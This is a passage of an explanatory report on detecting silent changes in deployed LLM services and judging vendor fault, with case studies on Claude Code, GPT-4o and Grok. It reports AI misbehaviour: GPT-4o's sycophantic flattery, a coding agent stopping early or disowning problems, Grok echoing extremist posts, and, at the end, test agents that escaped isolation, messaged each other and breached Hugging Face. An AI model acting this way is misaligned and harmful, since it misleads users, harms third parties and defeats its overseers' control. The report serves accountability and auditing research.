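The last step is necessary because log-probabilities fluctuate even when the service hasn't changed. They depend slightly on which other customers' requests the server is processing and on the hardware it uses. In this invented example, a tester sends four requests a day and tracks the log-probabilities of two tokens.

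| Day | Log-probabilities of "It" | Average | Log-probabilities of "The" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −0.70, −0.72, −0.69, −0.71 | −0.705 | −1.50, −1.47, −1.52, −1.49 | −1.495 |
| Tuesday | −0.71, −0.70, −0.73, −0.70 | −0.710 | −1.49, −1.51, −1.48, −1.48 | −1.490 |
| Wednesday | −0.80, −0.78, −0.81, −0.79 | −0.795 | −1.36, −1.38, −1.35, −1.37 | −1.365 |

From Monday to Tuesday both averages move by 0.005, so S is 0.005. There are 70 ways to divide the eight replies into two groups of four, and 62 of them give an S at least that large, so this difference doesn't suggest a change. From Tuesday to Wednesday the averages move by 0.085 and 0.125, and S is 0.105. Only the real division and the same division with the two days swapped give an S that large, so the p-value is 2 in 70, or about 3%.

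The probability of "It" has fallen only from about 49% to 45%. Someone who could see only the chosen words and counted how often "It" came up would need about 2,400 replies from each day to have an 80% chance of noticing the change.

To measure the test's sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered copies of five small open models. The test could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one example. A changed copy produced a larger S than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a test based on a hundred algebra questions and 67.0% for one that compares longer samples of text. Guessing would score 50%. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year with their method, $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the text samples. All three methods had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the parameters much less.

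### Changes at hosts of open models

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 companies, where an endpoint is one model as served by one company. They queried the endpoints every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. Since nobody could tell them when real changes had happened, they set a cautious threshold. They compared each day's replies with the previous day's and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, so they would not have flagged the much smaller shift in the earlier example.

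They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. When they asked some of the companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed or denied a particular change.

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because most of the endpoints served such models. OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure had 3 suspected changes in a combined 11.3 years of observation. The other seven companies, which mainly host open models, had 34 in 31.5 years, about four times the rate, though three changes are too few for a precise comparison.

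Nobody can alter weights that a user has already downloaded, but a customer who pays a host to run an open-weight model doesn't use her own copy. The host chooses the numerical precision, the hardware, the serving software and any default system prompt, and can change them overnight without touching the published file. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that ordinary operations can change what an endpoint delivers while the provider still considers it the same model. With open weights, the customer can compare the host's answers with those of a fixed reference copy, if she can afford to run one.

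A complaint about a silent update requires a material change in behaviour, which an alarm from this test does not prove. On one endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which the researchers attributed to a superficial change in the software that converts text to tokens. After an alarm, the librarian would have to repeat her 200 questions to find out whether the refusals had changed too. Chauvin and colleagues similarly recommend running a cheap test constantly and investigating more fully when it detects a change.

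The method also depends on what vendors and hosts choose to offer. In 2025, only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which made one-token tests impossible by that route. A vendor could also hide changes by recognising the monitoring prompt and treating it differently from other prompts.

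Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, have since developed a test that needs only the output tokens. They search for prompts to which two answers are nearly tied as the most likely. At a low temperature, even a slight change in the model can change which answer appears. They report that the test performs as well as the best methods that use log-probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of existing methods. However, their analysis relies on low temperatures, and a customer of Claude Fable 5.1 can't lower the temperature.

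### Eighteen months of one scientific task

Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, show how such changes can affect a customer. Over 18 months, they asked OpenAI's models to predict the band gaps of the same materials with the same prompts. (A band gap is an energy that largely determines how well a material conducts electricity.) They calculated how far each model's error deviated from its own average.

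| Model | Average error (electronvolts) | Largest deviation from that average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| A GPT model fine-tuned for the task | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

Venugopal and colleagues trace the 43% to a change of endpoint on 20 November 2024. They call that update undocumented but also cite OpenAI for it, so OpenAI may have disclosed it. They offer no such explanation for the other models, whose smaller deviations could come from updates or from chance. Chen and colleagues ran each version twice to separate the two, but the figures Venugopal and colleagues published don't separate them. The 13% still gives customers who pay for their own fine-tuned model a reason not to assume that its results will stay the same.

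### Testing whether a host serves the advertised model

A host can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises, which is called substitution. Blame would be easier to assign here than in most cases, because the host would not have delivered what it sold. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) treats detecting substitution as a statistical test, which starts by assuming that the host's answers follow the same probabilities as the advertised model's. The test can wrongly flag an honest host (a false positive) or miss a substitution (a false negative).

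Cai and colleagues found that tests based on text alone miss a good deal. Classifiers that can usually tell different models apart scored about 50%, no better than chance, when they had to distinguish a model from its own quantized version. Asking a model for its name didn't reveal quantization either, and a system prompt could often make it give another company's name. They also tried Model Equality Testing, which compares samples of the host's answers with those from a trusted copy. When only 20% of the answers came from a quantized version, the test flagged the host about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an honest host. They discuss special hardware as a stronger form of proof, but the host would have to install it.

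An honest host can also fail these tests if it adds a default system prompt, discourages repeated words or uses a different temperature, because each of these changes the answers. *Forty Questions* cites a 2026 study, AgentProv, in which a system prompt added by the host led Model Equality Testing to reject honestly served models 67% of the time.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to allow for such settings. The tester needs the advertised model's weights, and runs them to measure how improbable each of the host's answers is. The surprisal of a token is minus its log-probability, and each answer gets a score:

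z = (total surprisal − expected total surprisal) / standard deviation

The expected total and standard deviation are those of text that the advertised model would write at a given temperature. An honest host's settings tend to move all the scores together, so the tester picks the temperature that brings their sum closest to zero. Substituting another model tends to leave a few answers improbable at any temperature. The tester counts the answers with z above 3 and accuses the host only if that count is higher than honest use of the advertised model would produce under any of 16 to 19 plausible combinations of settings.

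*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) studied unofficial services known as shadow APIs. Its two rows come from a trial with controlled substitutions. One of the tests in that trial, LLMmap, identifies models from their answers to a few specially written questions.

| Test and source | What the host did | False alarms | Substitutions detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap, in *Real Money, Fake Models* | Controlled substitutions | 3% | 95% |
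| Model Equality Testing, in *Real Money, Fake Models* | Controlled substitutions | 4.7% | 81% |
| Model Equality Testing, in Cai and colleagues | 20% of answers from a quantized version | 5%, by design | About 5% |
| Model Equality Testing, adjusted for honest settings, in *API-TAIL* | 10% of answers from another model | At most 0.5% | 0% |
| *API-TAIL*, with 200 requests | 10% of answers from another model | At most 6.9% | 0–100%, median 99% |

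The 0% in the last row is for an earlier release of the same model, served on its developer's own platform. The test never detected it, even with 400 requests, although it detected the same release on another host 69% of the time with 200. The false-alarm figure is based on 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest from the hosts' published information and a brief check of their settings, so a secret substitution at one of them would have gone unnoticed.

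Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem if few hosts cheat. If one host in a hundred cheats, a test with LLMmap's error rates would, on average, flag about three honest hosts for every cheating host it caught. An alarm from such a test justifies a closer look at the host but is not enough evidence to name it publicly.

*Forty Questions* shows what a closer look can involve. Its method identified 92 of 96 endpoints on OpenRouter as the model they advertised. The other four had different explanations, as far as anyone could tell:

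- An endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick called itself Gemma 4, which is a Google model. Its bills also matched Gemma's token counts exactly on three test messages. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release and did not address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts from its own records, and the endpoint later disappeared from the site.
- An endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 behaved like that model with its reasoning turned off. Its bills showed 19 extra input tokens, which all but vanished when the tester supplied a system prompt of her own, so the provider had probably added a default one. This looks like a difference in settings.
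- An endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2, run by the model's own developer, most resembled a newer release. Either the developer was serving that release under the old name, or a hidden 12-token text was changing the answers.
- An endpoint for DeepSeek V4 Flash resembled different models on different days, and its identity remains unresolved.

When a provider charges by the token, its bills show roughly how much text the model received. They may show the length of a hidden instruction, but not its contents or who wrote it. The bill for a one-line question listed 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7, compared with 12 on GPT-4o. The Grok request passed through OpenRouter, so the extra text could have come from either OpenRouter or Grok's provider.

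### What a date adds

The date the refusals began can help the librarian narrow down the possible causes. If the library changed neither its prompt nor its catalogue that week, its own settings are an unlikely cause. If she also monitors the vendor's own service and a second host, a change in all three on the same day suggests that the vendor is responsible.

She may be able to distinguish some components. Retraining the model or rewriting its system prompt would normally change the log-probabilities even for an unrelated prompt such as "x", while a filter that reacts only to A's elections would not. So if refusals jump while those log-probabilities stay within their usual range, a new filter or router becomes a more likely cause than a new model. This is only an inference, and a light LoRA update could go undetected.

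The date of a shift is much weaker evidence of who decided on the change or how much care they took. A host might have lowered the numerical precision to save money without running any tests. It might have tested the change thoroughly but missed the one topic where it caused a problem, or it might have rushed out a fix for a security flaw. All three could produce the same shift at the same hour, but the host would be much more at fault in some cases than in others. Nebius's reply shows that the company knows it makes changes, but not whether it checks their effects.

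With a date, however, the librarian can ask the vendor what it deployed between two and three o'clock on 12 May, and what its tests showed beforehand. The vendor either has a record or has to admit that it doesn't, so this question is harder to evade than "Why does your model refuse to discuss A?", which a vendor can answer with generalities about safety.

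## Users' records and vendors' explanations compared

In early 2026, many users of Claude Code complained that it had become worse and asked Anthropic what it had changed. Claude Code is a coding agent, a program that passes a user's requests to a Claude model and lets it read and edit files and run commands on the user's computer. Anthropic at first defended most of its changes. On 23 April it published a postmortem, an account of what went wrong and why, and admitted three mistakes. Some users had kept detailed logs, so outsiders can compare Anthropic's explanations with records it did not control.

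### Who produced the outside analysis

On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in chipmaker AMD's AI group, filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's public GitHub page under the account name stellaraccident. According to PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*, people identified her because she had linked to the account in a LinkedIn post. VentureBeat and other outlets credited her with the long statistical analysis in the issue.

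The numbers in the complaint Laurenzo filed came from another developer's logs. In the full text on GitHub, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) explains that Claude produced it from his own data. In *Issue*, a Hacker News thread about the complaint, a user called noxa claimed to be the author and linked to one of benvanik's scripts, so the two are probably the same person. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the analysis, using logs of work on four projects by a developer it calls Ben. According to TechRadar, Laurenzo wrote that every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences, but the published figures describe only Ben's use.

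Claude ended the analysis by asking Anthropic to give back its ability to think. The plea adds nothing to the evidence because, as Claude wrote in the same note, it can't tell from the inside how deeply it is thinking.

### What the logs show

The logs run from 30 January to 1 April. They contain 6,852 sessions, 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, which are the model's requests to read or edit a file or run a command. The model read 6.6 files for every file it edited between 30 January and 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files that it hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Ben interrupted the model 0.9 times per thousand tool calls in the first period, 5.9 times in the second, and 11.4 times in the last nine days of the logs.

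Some of the other figures are weaker evidence. Ben wrote a script to catch the model using phrases such as "good stopping point" when it tried to stop early or disown a problem. The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But he wrote it in response to such incidents, so the earlier count may be zero only because the script wasn't running yet.

He also ran more Claude Code sessions at a time in March, five to ten or more across ten projects, compared with one to three in February. His requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341, while the number of prompts he typed hardly changed. Each agent therefore got less of his attention, which could have affected its work. A Hacker News commenter suggested that the 191,000 lines of code Ben's agents had produced in a weekend may have been too tangled for any model to maintain. The baseline is also small. The percentages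 imply about 1,200 edits in the first period, compared with 15,000 in the March period, and Ben had lost most of his January logs.

The growth in use can't explain the whole decline, because the model was already down to 2.8 reads per edit in the week of 16 February, before Ben scaled up. The logs are good evidence that the model behaved differently for him by late February, but much weaker evidence of how far its work had deteriorated, or why.

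Few users could repeat the analysis on their own records, because Claude Code deletes old logs after a few weeks unless the user changes a setting. According to Anthropic's changelog (2026), a bug fixed on 10 April could make the program ignore that setting in some configurations.

### Whether hidden reasoning meant less reasoning

The model's reasoning began to disappear gradually from Ben's logs on 5 March, and from 12 March the logs contained none. Each block still had a signature, a long string of characters. McCanna's *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* explains that the signature holds the reasoning in encrypted form and that Anthropic keeps the key. In 7,146 blocks with both a signature and visible reasoning, the lengths of the two were closely correlated (0.971). Claude used the signatures to estimate how much reasoning was hidden.

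| Period | Reasoning hidden | Estimated median reasoning | Reads per edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January – 8 February | 0% | 2,200 characters | 6.3 (week of 2 February) |
| Late February | 0% | 720 characters | 3.2 (week of 23 February) |
| 1–5 March | At most 1.5% | 560 characters | 2.5 (week of 2 March) |
| From 12 March | 100% | 600 characters | 1.7 (week of 16 March) |

The analysis's own figures don't support its opening claim that the hiding "correlates precisely" with the decline in quality. The estimated reasoning fell by two-thirds before Anthropic hid any of it, and was slightly higher after the hiding was complete than just before it began. The hiding may have made the earlier fall harder to notice, as Claude also argued, but it can't have caused it.

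Noxa went further and accused Anthropic of varying the amount of reasoning with demand and concealing this from customers. Claude tested the claim about demand by comparing times of day. Before 8 March, the estimate was about 10% higher in the evening and at night than during Californian working hours, and afterwards it was about 18% lower. Claude still saw signs of rationing, because the highest hourly median was 8.8 times the lowest after 8 March, compared with 2.6 times before. But the highest median after 8 March came from only 13 blocks. Without that hour and another with 50 blocks, the later ratio is also 2.6.

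### Anthropic's first explanation

Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on Hacker News on 6 April under the username bcherny. He wrote that hiding the reasoning was "a UI-only change" that reduced delays and did not affect the reasoning itself. Someone analysing saved logs might mistake hidden reasoning for missing reasoning.

This answered only part of the complaint, because Claude had used the signatures to account for hidden text and had found the fall in February, when nothing was hidden. Cherny cited two other changes to explain that fall. On 9 February, with the release of Opus 4.6, Anthropic made adaptive thinking the default, which let the model set the length of its own reasoning. On 3 March it lowered the default effort setting, which also affects how much the model reasons, to medium. The second change came too late to explain the February fall, so of the two,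 only adaptive thinking could account for it.

Later in the discussion, Cherny read five transcripts that a user had sent. The company's records showed that these sessions had requested high effort every time, so the new default hadn't caused the problem. The model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number and a list of software packages. On turns with long reasoning, its answers were correct. He concluded that the data pointed to adaptive thinking "under-allocating reasoning on certain turns" and suggested switching it off. One user reported a huge improvement after doing so, while another still got poor results. Readers pointed out that the GitHub issue was already closed, although Cherny was now describing a possible fault in the product rather than just a setting that users had overlooked.

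The company conceded less in public. Cherny replied "This is false" to the accusation that Anthropic had secretly weakened Claude Code, according to VentureBeat, and his colleague Thariq Shihipar denied that the company degrades its models to cope with demand. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that the company declined in mid-April to answer specific questions on the record about the complaints.

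### The postmortem of 23 April

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes:

1. On 4 March (a day later than in Cherny's account), Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium, because long reasoning could make the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits. A message in the program told users about the change.
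2. On 26 March, it released a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn, so the model kept losing its reasons for what it was doing. Each deletion also forced the service to process stored text again, which Anthropic believes is why some users ran through their usage limits faster.
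3. On 16 April, it added a system prompt instruction that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. A broader set of tests later included one on which this lowered scores by 3%.

These changes affected different people at different times. A user who had manually set the effort to high was unaffected by the first, and one who never left a session idle for an hour was unaffected by the second. The third took effect nine days after Anthropic reversed the first. Together they looked like one broad and erratic decline, and comparing averages before and after any single date would have mixed their effects. Anthropic also says that the early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and that at first neither its tests nor its employees' use reproduced the problems.

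Outside research makes this kind of cause plausible. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a study of successive releases of coding agents' software, reports that agents tended to do worse after releases with large changes to the code that communicates with the model's provider. The correlation was modest, at −0.34, or −0.22 after adjustment for other factors. In one release, the developers changed how the software translated the model's tool requests, and tests of the tools themselves couldn't detect the change.

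The next table places the three causes among other changes to Claude or Claude Code that Anthropic's employees confirmed in public.

| Date in 2026 | Change | A cause in the postmortem? |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Adaptive thinking becomes the default | No |
| 3 or 4 March | Default effort falls from high to medium | Yes, reversed on 7 April |
| 5–12 March | Reasoning disappears from Ben's logs | No |
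| 6 March | Stored prompts expire sooner for some requests | No |
| 26 March | Many subscribers use up their session limits faster at peak hours | No |
| 26 March | Bug repeatedly deletes reasoning | Yes, fixed on 10 April |
| 16 April | System prompt limits the length of text | Yes, reversed on 20 April |

### Where the accounts agree and differ

| Users' claim | Cherny, 6 April | Postmortem, 23 April | What an outsider could check |
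|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code got worse | Medium effort was a "sweet spot" for most users | Confirmed for some users; medium effort was "the wrong tradeoff" | Symptoms, in saved logs |
| The decline began in February | Adaptive thinking may have played a part | The earliest cause dates from 4 March | Dates, in saved logs |
| Hiding the reasoning concealed a cut | The change affected only the display | Not addressed | Very little, because the reasoning is encrypted |
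| The model forgot and repeated things | Not addressed | A bug deleted its reasoning | Possibly the program's outgoing requests, if someone saved them |
| Anthropic saved on computing power | Not addressed | "We never intentionally degrade our models" | Nothing about motive |

The postmortem confirmed that many of the symptoms users had described were real. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concludes that the symptoms in the outside analysis "align closely" with the three causes. The dates fit less well. Ben's logs end on 1 April, two weeks before the instruction about length, and the bug can have affected only their last week. Of the three causes, only the lower effort setting could explain the figures for 8 to 23 March, but noxa wrote that he had used maximum effort with adaptive thinking switched off. If he used those settings throughout March, none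 of the three causes explains those figures.

Cherny's claim that the hiding affected only the display may also need a small correction. According to the postmortem, a change in how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, which made it harder for engineers to reproduce. If this was the same change, it affected more than the display, although it protected users from the bug.

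The postmortem's explanation of why users reached their usage limits early is plausible but incomplete. On 26 March, the day the bug appeared, Anthropic also began to count peak-hour use more heavily, and Shihipar expected about 7% of users to reach session limits that they wouldn't have reached before. The change of 6 March, which an Anthropic engineer confirmed but defended as intentional, may also be a cause. A subscriber who reached a limit sooner than usual in late March can't tell how much each of the three contributed.

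InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that the instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. The phrases this user quoted, such as "short and concise", aren't the word limits that Anthropic described, so the user and Anthropic could both be right. Another complaint, that Claude Code hands tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than users expect, doesn't appear in the postmortem.

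Some outsiders were wrong too. One widely shared post claimed that Opus 4.6 fell from 83.3% to 68.3% on a test for invented facts. The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from thirty. On the six tasks in both runs, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%. The post was poor evidence of a decline, though the broader complaint turned out to be justified.

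### What each cause implies about fault

The lower effort setting was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic had the control and awareness that blame requires, because it set the default and knew from its tests that quality would fall slightly. It did announce the change, and most users could undo it with one command, though Nolan reports that Pro subscribers who used Claude's desktop app or Cowork, a related product, could not. The company's later regret doesn't make the choice unreasonable on 4 March, when other users were complaining about long waits. Anthropic is easier to criticise for keeping the setting for 34 days, because complaints began soon after the change and the company could see that most people never altered the default.

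The bug was unintentional, so fault depends on whether reasonable care would have caught it. The code had passed several reviews and automated tests. Anthropic wrote the change for idle sessions, though it calls them a "corner case". Returning to an idle session and continuing for a few turns seems an obvious test. Engineers may have run it and seen nothing wrong, because the display change suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Without the test records, an outsider can't tell whether the engineers were careless or unlucky.

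Anthropic didn't test the instruction about length adequately. It had tried the instruction for several weeks and found no loss of quality, but removed it within four days of release, after running a broader set of tests. It could presumably have run those tests earlier, and it had reason to be careful because it had been investigating complaints for about six weeks. But the harm may have been slight. Anthropic doesn't state how many tests it ran or how uncertain the 3% drop is, and one poor result among many can be due to chance, though the score fell for two models. Anthropic later promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. The release would have been a breach of duty under that rule, but the rule didn't exist at the time.

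The programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded on his blog from the postmortem that "the models themselves were not to blame". This distinction matters to engineers but not to customers with a complaint, because Anthropic runs both the model and the software around it. On the day of the postmortem, the company reset every subscriber's usage limits, a small compensation it could offer without settling how much it was at fault for each cause.

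### GPT-4o and the testers' warning

OpenAI's explanation of a failure in 2025 shows more clearly what only a vendor can disclose. On 24 and 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI had recognised the problem by 27 April, changed the system prompt that night and began to restore the earlier version the next day.

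OpenAI first wrote, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, is much more specific about the training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

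The second post also describes how OpenAI decided to release the update. The company's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests checked for it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable results and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

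These facts bear directly on culpability because they show that OpenAI could have held the update back, knew of the general risk, had received a warning and had not measured the behaviour in question. OpenAI would have been less to blame if it had released the same parameters without any tester objecting. But nobody could tell that history from the real one by querying the model, or even with full access to its weights.

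The warning was vague, which counts somewhat in OpenAI's favour. No one explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI might be excused on this point if blame requires foresight of the specific harm, but probably not if it requires only a general belief that something could go wrong, especially as the company's own published guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy.

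OpenAI describes its decision more firmly than the cause. It calls its explanation of the cause an "early assessment" of changes that "may have played a part". It doesn't report retraining the model without the new signal, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues retrained theirs after correcting faulty data. The ratings are a plausible cause, and OpenAI was in a good position to identify it, but outsiders have seen no experiment that confirms it.

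Willison (2025) called the first post "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage. A reader of only the first would have concluded that OpenAI made a mistake in training. Both posts may be accurate, but the first left out the testers' doubts and the decision to proceed, which matter most in assigning blame.

### Grok's instructions

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, has twice blamed instructions instead of the model. In May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about other things. xAI announced that on 14 May someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, which directed it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The person had got round the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and began to publish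 Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

In July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and said that an update to software outside the language model had added outdated instructions to Grok's prompt for 16 hours. The instructions included matching the tone of the posts Grok answered and not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. According to xAI, they led Grok to echo extremist posts.

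The word "unauthorised" shifts only part of the blame from the company to an employee, because xAI decided who could edit the prompt and how easily they could avoid review. It also had a warning in February 2025, when its co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an employee for an unapproved instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The July explanation involves no disobedient employee. If it is correct, the company's own update caused the failure, and the remaining question is how xAI had tested the update.

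Outsiders can compare a vendor's account with its published prompts. In July, anyone could see that xAI had recently told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that it deleted this line after the scandal began. Researchers can also give a published prompt to the same model through xAI's developer service, with and without the suspect line, and see whether the behaviour changes. This test only approximates the bot on X, which also receives other users' posts.

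But a published prompt doesn't prove what the live system received. According to xAI's account of what happened in July, software added old instructions to the prompt, and a reader of the intended prompt would have had no reason to suspect this. To check that account, an investigator would need a record of the complete text that reached the model. A published prompt also can't show who made the unauthorised change in May, or whether a manager had asked for it.

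### How much a postmortem proves

A vendor writes its own postmortem and has an interest in how readers judge it, so its admissions of fault deserve more trust than its other statements. Companies seldom invent mistakes that make them look bad. OpenAI, for example, had no obvious reason to claim falsely that it had released an update despite its testers' doubts, so readers can treat that admission as close to established.

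By April 2026, many users suspected that Anthropic was cutting Claude's reasoning to save scarce computing power. In its postmortem, Anthropic admitted to a bug and two misjudgements, which was fairly easy to do when the alternative was a worse accusation. The postmortem is therefore strong evidence that the three mistakes happened, but weaker evidence that nothing else did.

Denials are even weaker evidence. In Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company denies that it lowered the effort setting because of a shortage of computing power. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company that had done so for this reason would deny it 90% of the time, and a company that had not would always deny it. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.1 in the company's favour, so a reader who began at even odds would end up 53% confident that the denial was true. Nolan (2026)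 reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that Anthropic acknowledged demand had stretched its infrastructure, but this doesn't settle the question either, because less reasoning saves computing power whatever the reason for it.

Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it had knowingly chosen a default setting that scored slightly lower in its tests. The statement is consistent with that choice only if "models" means the parameters and not the product that customers use.

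A postmortem is more useful if others can compare its details with their own records. Anthropic's postmortem gave dates and version numbers, but its changelog only partly matches them. The entry for 7 April records the return to high effort for business customers and people who pay by the request, but doesn't mention Pro or Max subscribers. The entry for 10 April lists dozens of fixes, but not the one for the bug that deleted reasoning.

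Delay makes such comparisons harder. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) quotes Rajesh Jethwa, an engineering executive, who notes that the postmortem came about seven weeks after the first change. By then, Claude Code would have deleted most users' logs from early March. Even with a prompt postmortem, users would be unable to check many facts about fault. If the librarian's vendor told her that it had installed a filter on 12 May and that nobody had warned against it, her weekly figures could support the date but not the claim about warnings.

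Vendors who publish detailed postmortems do not necessarily behave worse than those who publish none. OpenAI's second post gives readers more to blame the company for than its first because it is more candid, and if the public punished candour, vendors would soon publish shorter explanations. Vendors also choose which failures to explain, and all the cases here had already attracted wide attention, so they provide little evidence of how often vendors find and quietly fix problems that nobody outside has noticed.

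It is hardest to check whether a vendor's list of causes is complete. The decline in Ben's logs began in mid-February, but the first cause on Anthropic's list dates from 4 March. Ben's own way of working, adaptive thinking, or a change that Anthropic hasn't named may have caused the decline before that date. Cherny could look up how much the model had reasoned in the five sessions he examined. An independent investigator would need the same records for Ben's sessions to find out which explanation is right.

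## Outside investigators given inside records

Anthropic could let an independent investigator read its records of Ben's sessions without publishing them. More generally, a vendor can keep its weights closed to the public and still open its files to a few outsiders. Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of safeguard against leaks:

- Technical: the auditor gets de facto white-box access, so she can analyse the model and even fine-tune it, but not copy it.
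- Physical: she works in a secure room and leaves the sensitive material there.
- Legal: a contract obliges her to keep what she learns confidential and can set penalties for a leak. Auditors in other industries already work under legal safeguards.

Access to the model alone can't show what the vendor knew. If the librarian wants to find out what the vendor deployed on 12 May, somebody has to read its change log. An auditor could do that in a secure room and publish only the answer, for example that the vendor installed a filter that day although its tests had shown uneven refusals.

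In early 2024, according to Casper and colleagues, the known outside audits of leading closed models relied mainly on queries, with little inside information beyond summary documents. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave three outside researchers a much closer look after its AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The researchers worked on OpenAI's premises and read the agents' unedited reasoning. The arrangement used physical and legal safeguards but no technical one, because the researchers couldn't run anything on the model mainly involved.

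### The argument for starting with queries

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, list three drawbacks of inside access: it can expose trade secrets, it creates security and privacy risks, and it uses up auditors' limited money and expertise. They argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access and that anything further needs a justification. Black-box queries require few enough resources to repeat continually, the same test works on differently built systems, and an auditor can run it before a product's release.

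Cen and Alur also claim that evidence from queries can be attributed definitively to the AI system, while other evidence is less conclusive. Forty refusals prove that the librarian's chatbot refused, for instance, but slanted training data wouldn't prove that the chatbot is slanted. But query evidence attributes the behaviour to the system as a whole, and the librarian needs to know which company's part of it was responsible. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits can't reveal developers' intentions or whether they follow best practice, and may not supply what legal recourse requires. Culpability depends largely on those facts, so their disagreement with Casper and colleagues is mainly about where an audit should start.

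Cen and Alur decide how much more access an auditor needs by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor first presumes, for example, that the host's filter is not at fault, and the accuser must produce evidence that would be improbable if that were true. The auditor also decides how often she is willing to accuse an innocent party.

This lets her show precisely that queries aren't enough. If the filter and the vendor's training would produce the same answers equally often, a test that flags an innocent host 5% of the time will also flag a guilty one only 5% of the time. She has good grounds to ask for the filter's log, but not yet for the model's weights or the whole training history.

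### Tracing the Hugging Face breach to OpenAI

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into its infrastructure. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but didn't know which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

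The two companies made the connection by comparing records. OpenAI says in its technical report of August 2026 that it was investigating an alert on its network when it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents stored the files.

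Investigators could not have established this by querying the model, because queries can show what a model tends to do but not what particular copies of it did on a particular weekend.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in the attack, which gave them access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and some private code.

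### Six days with the records

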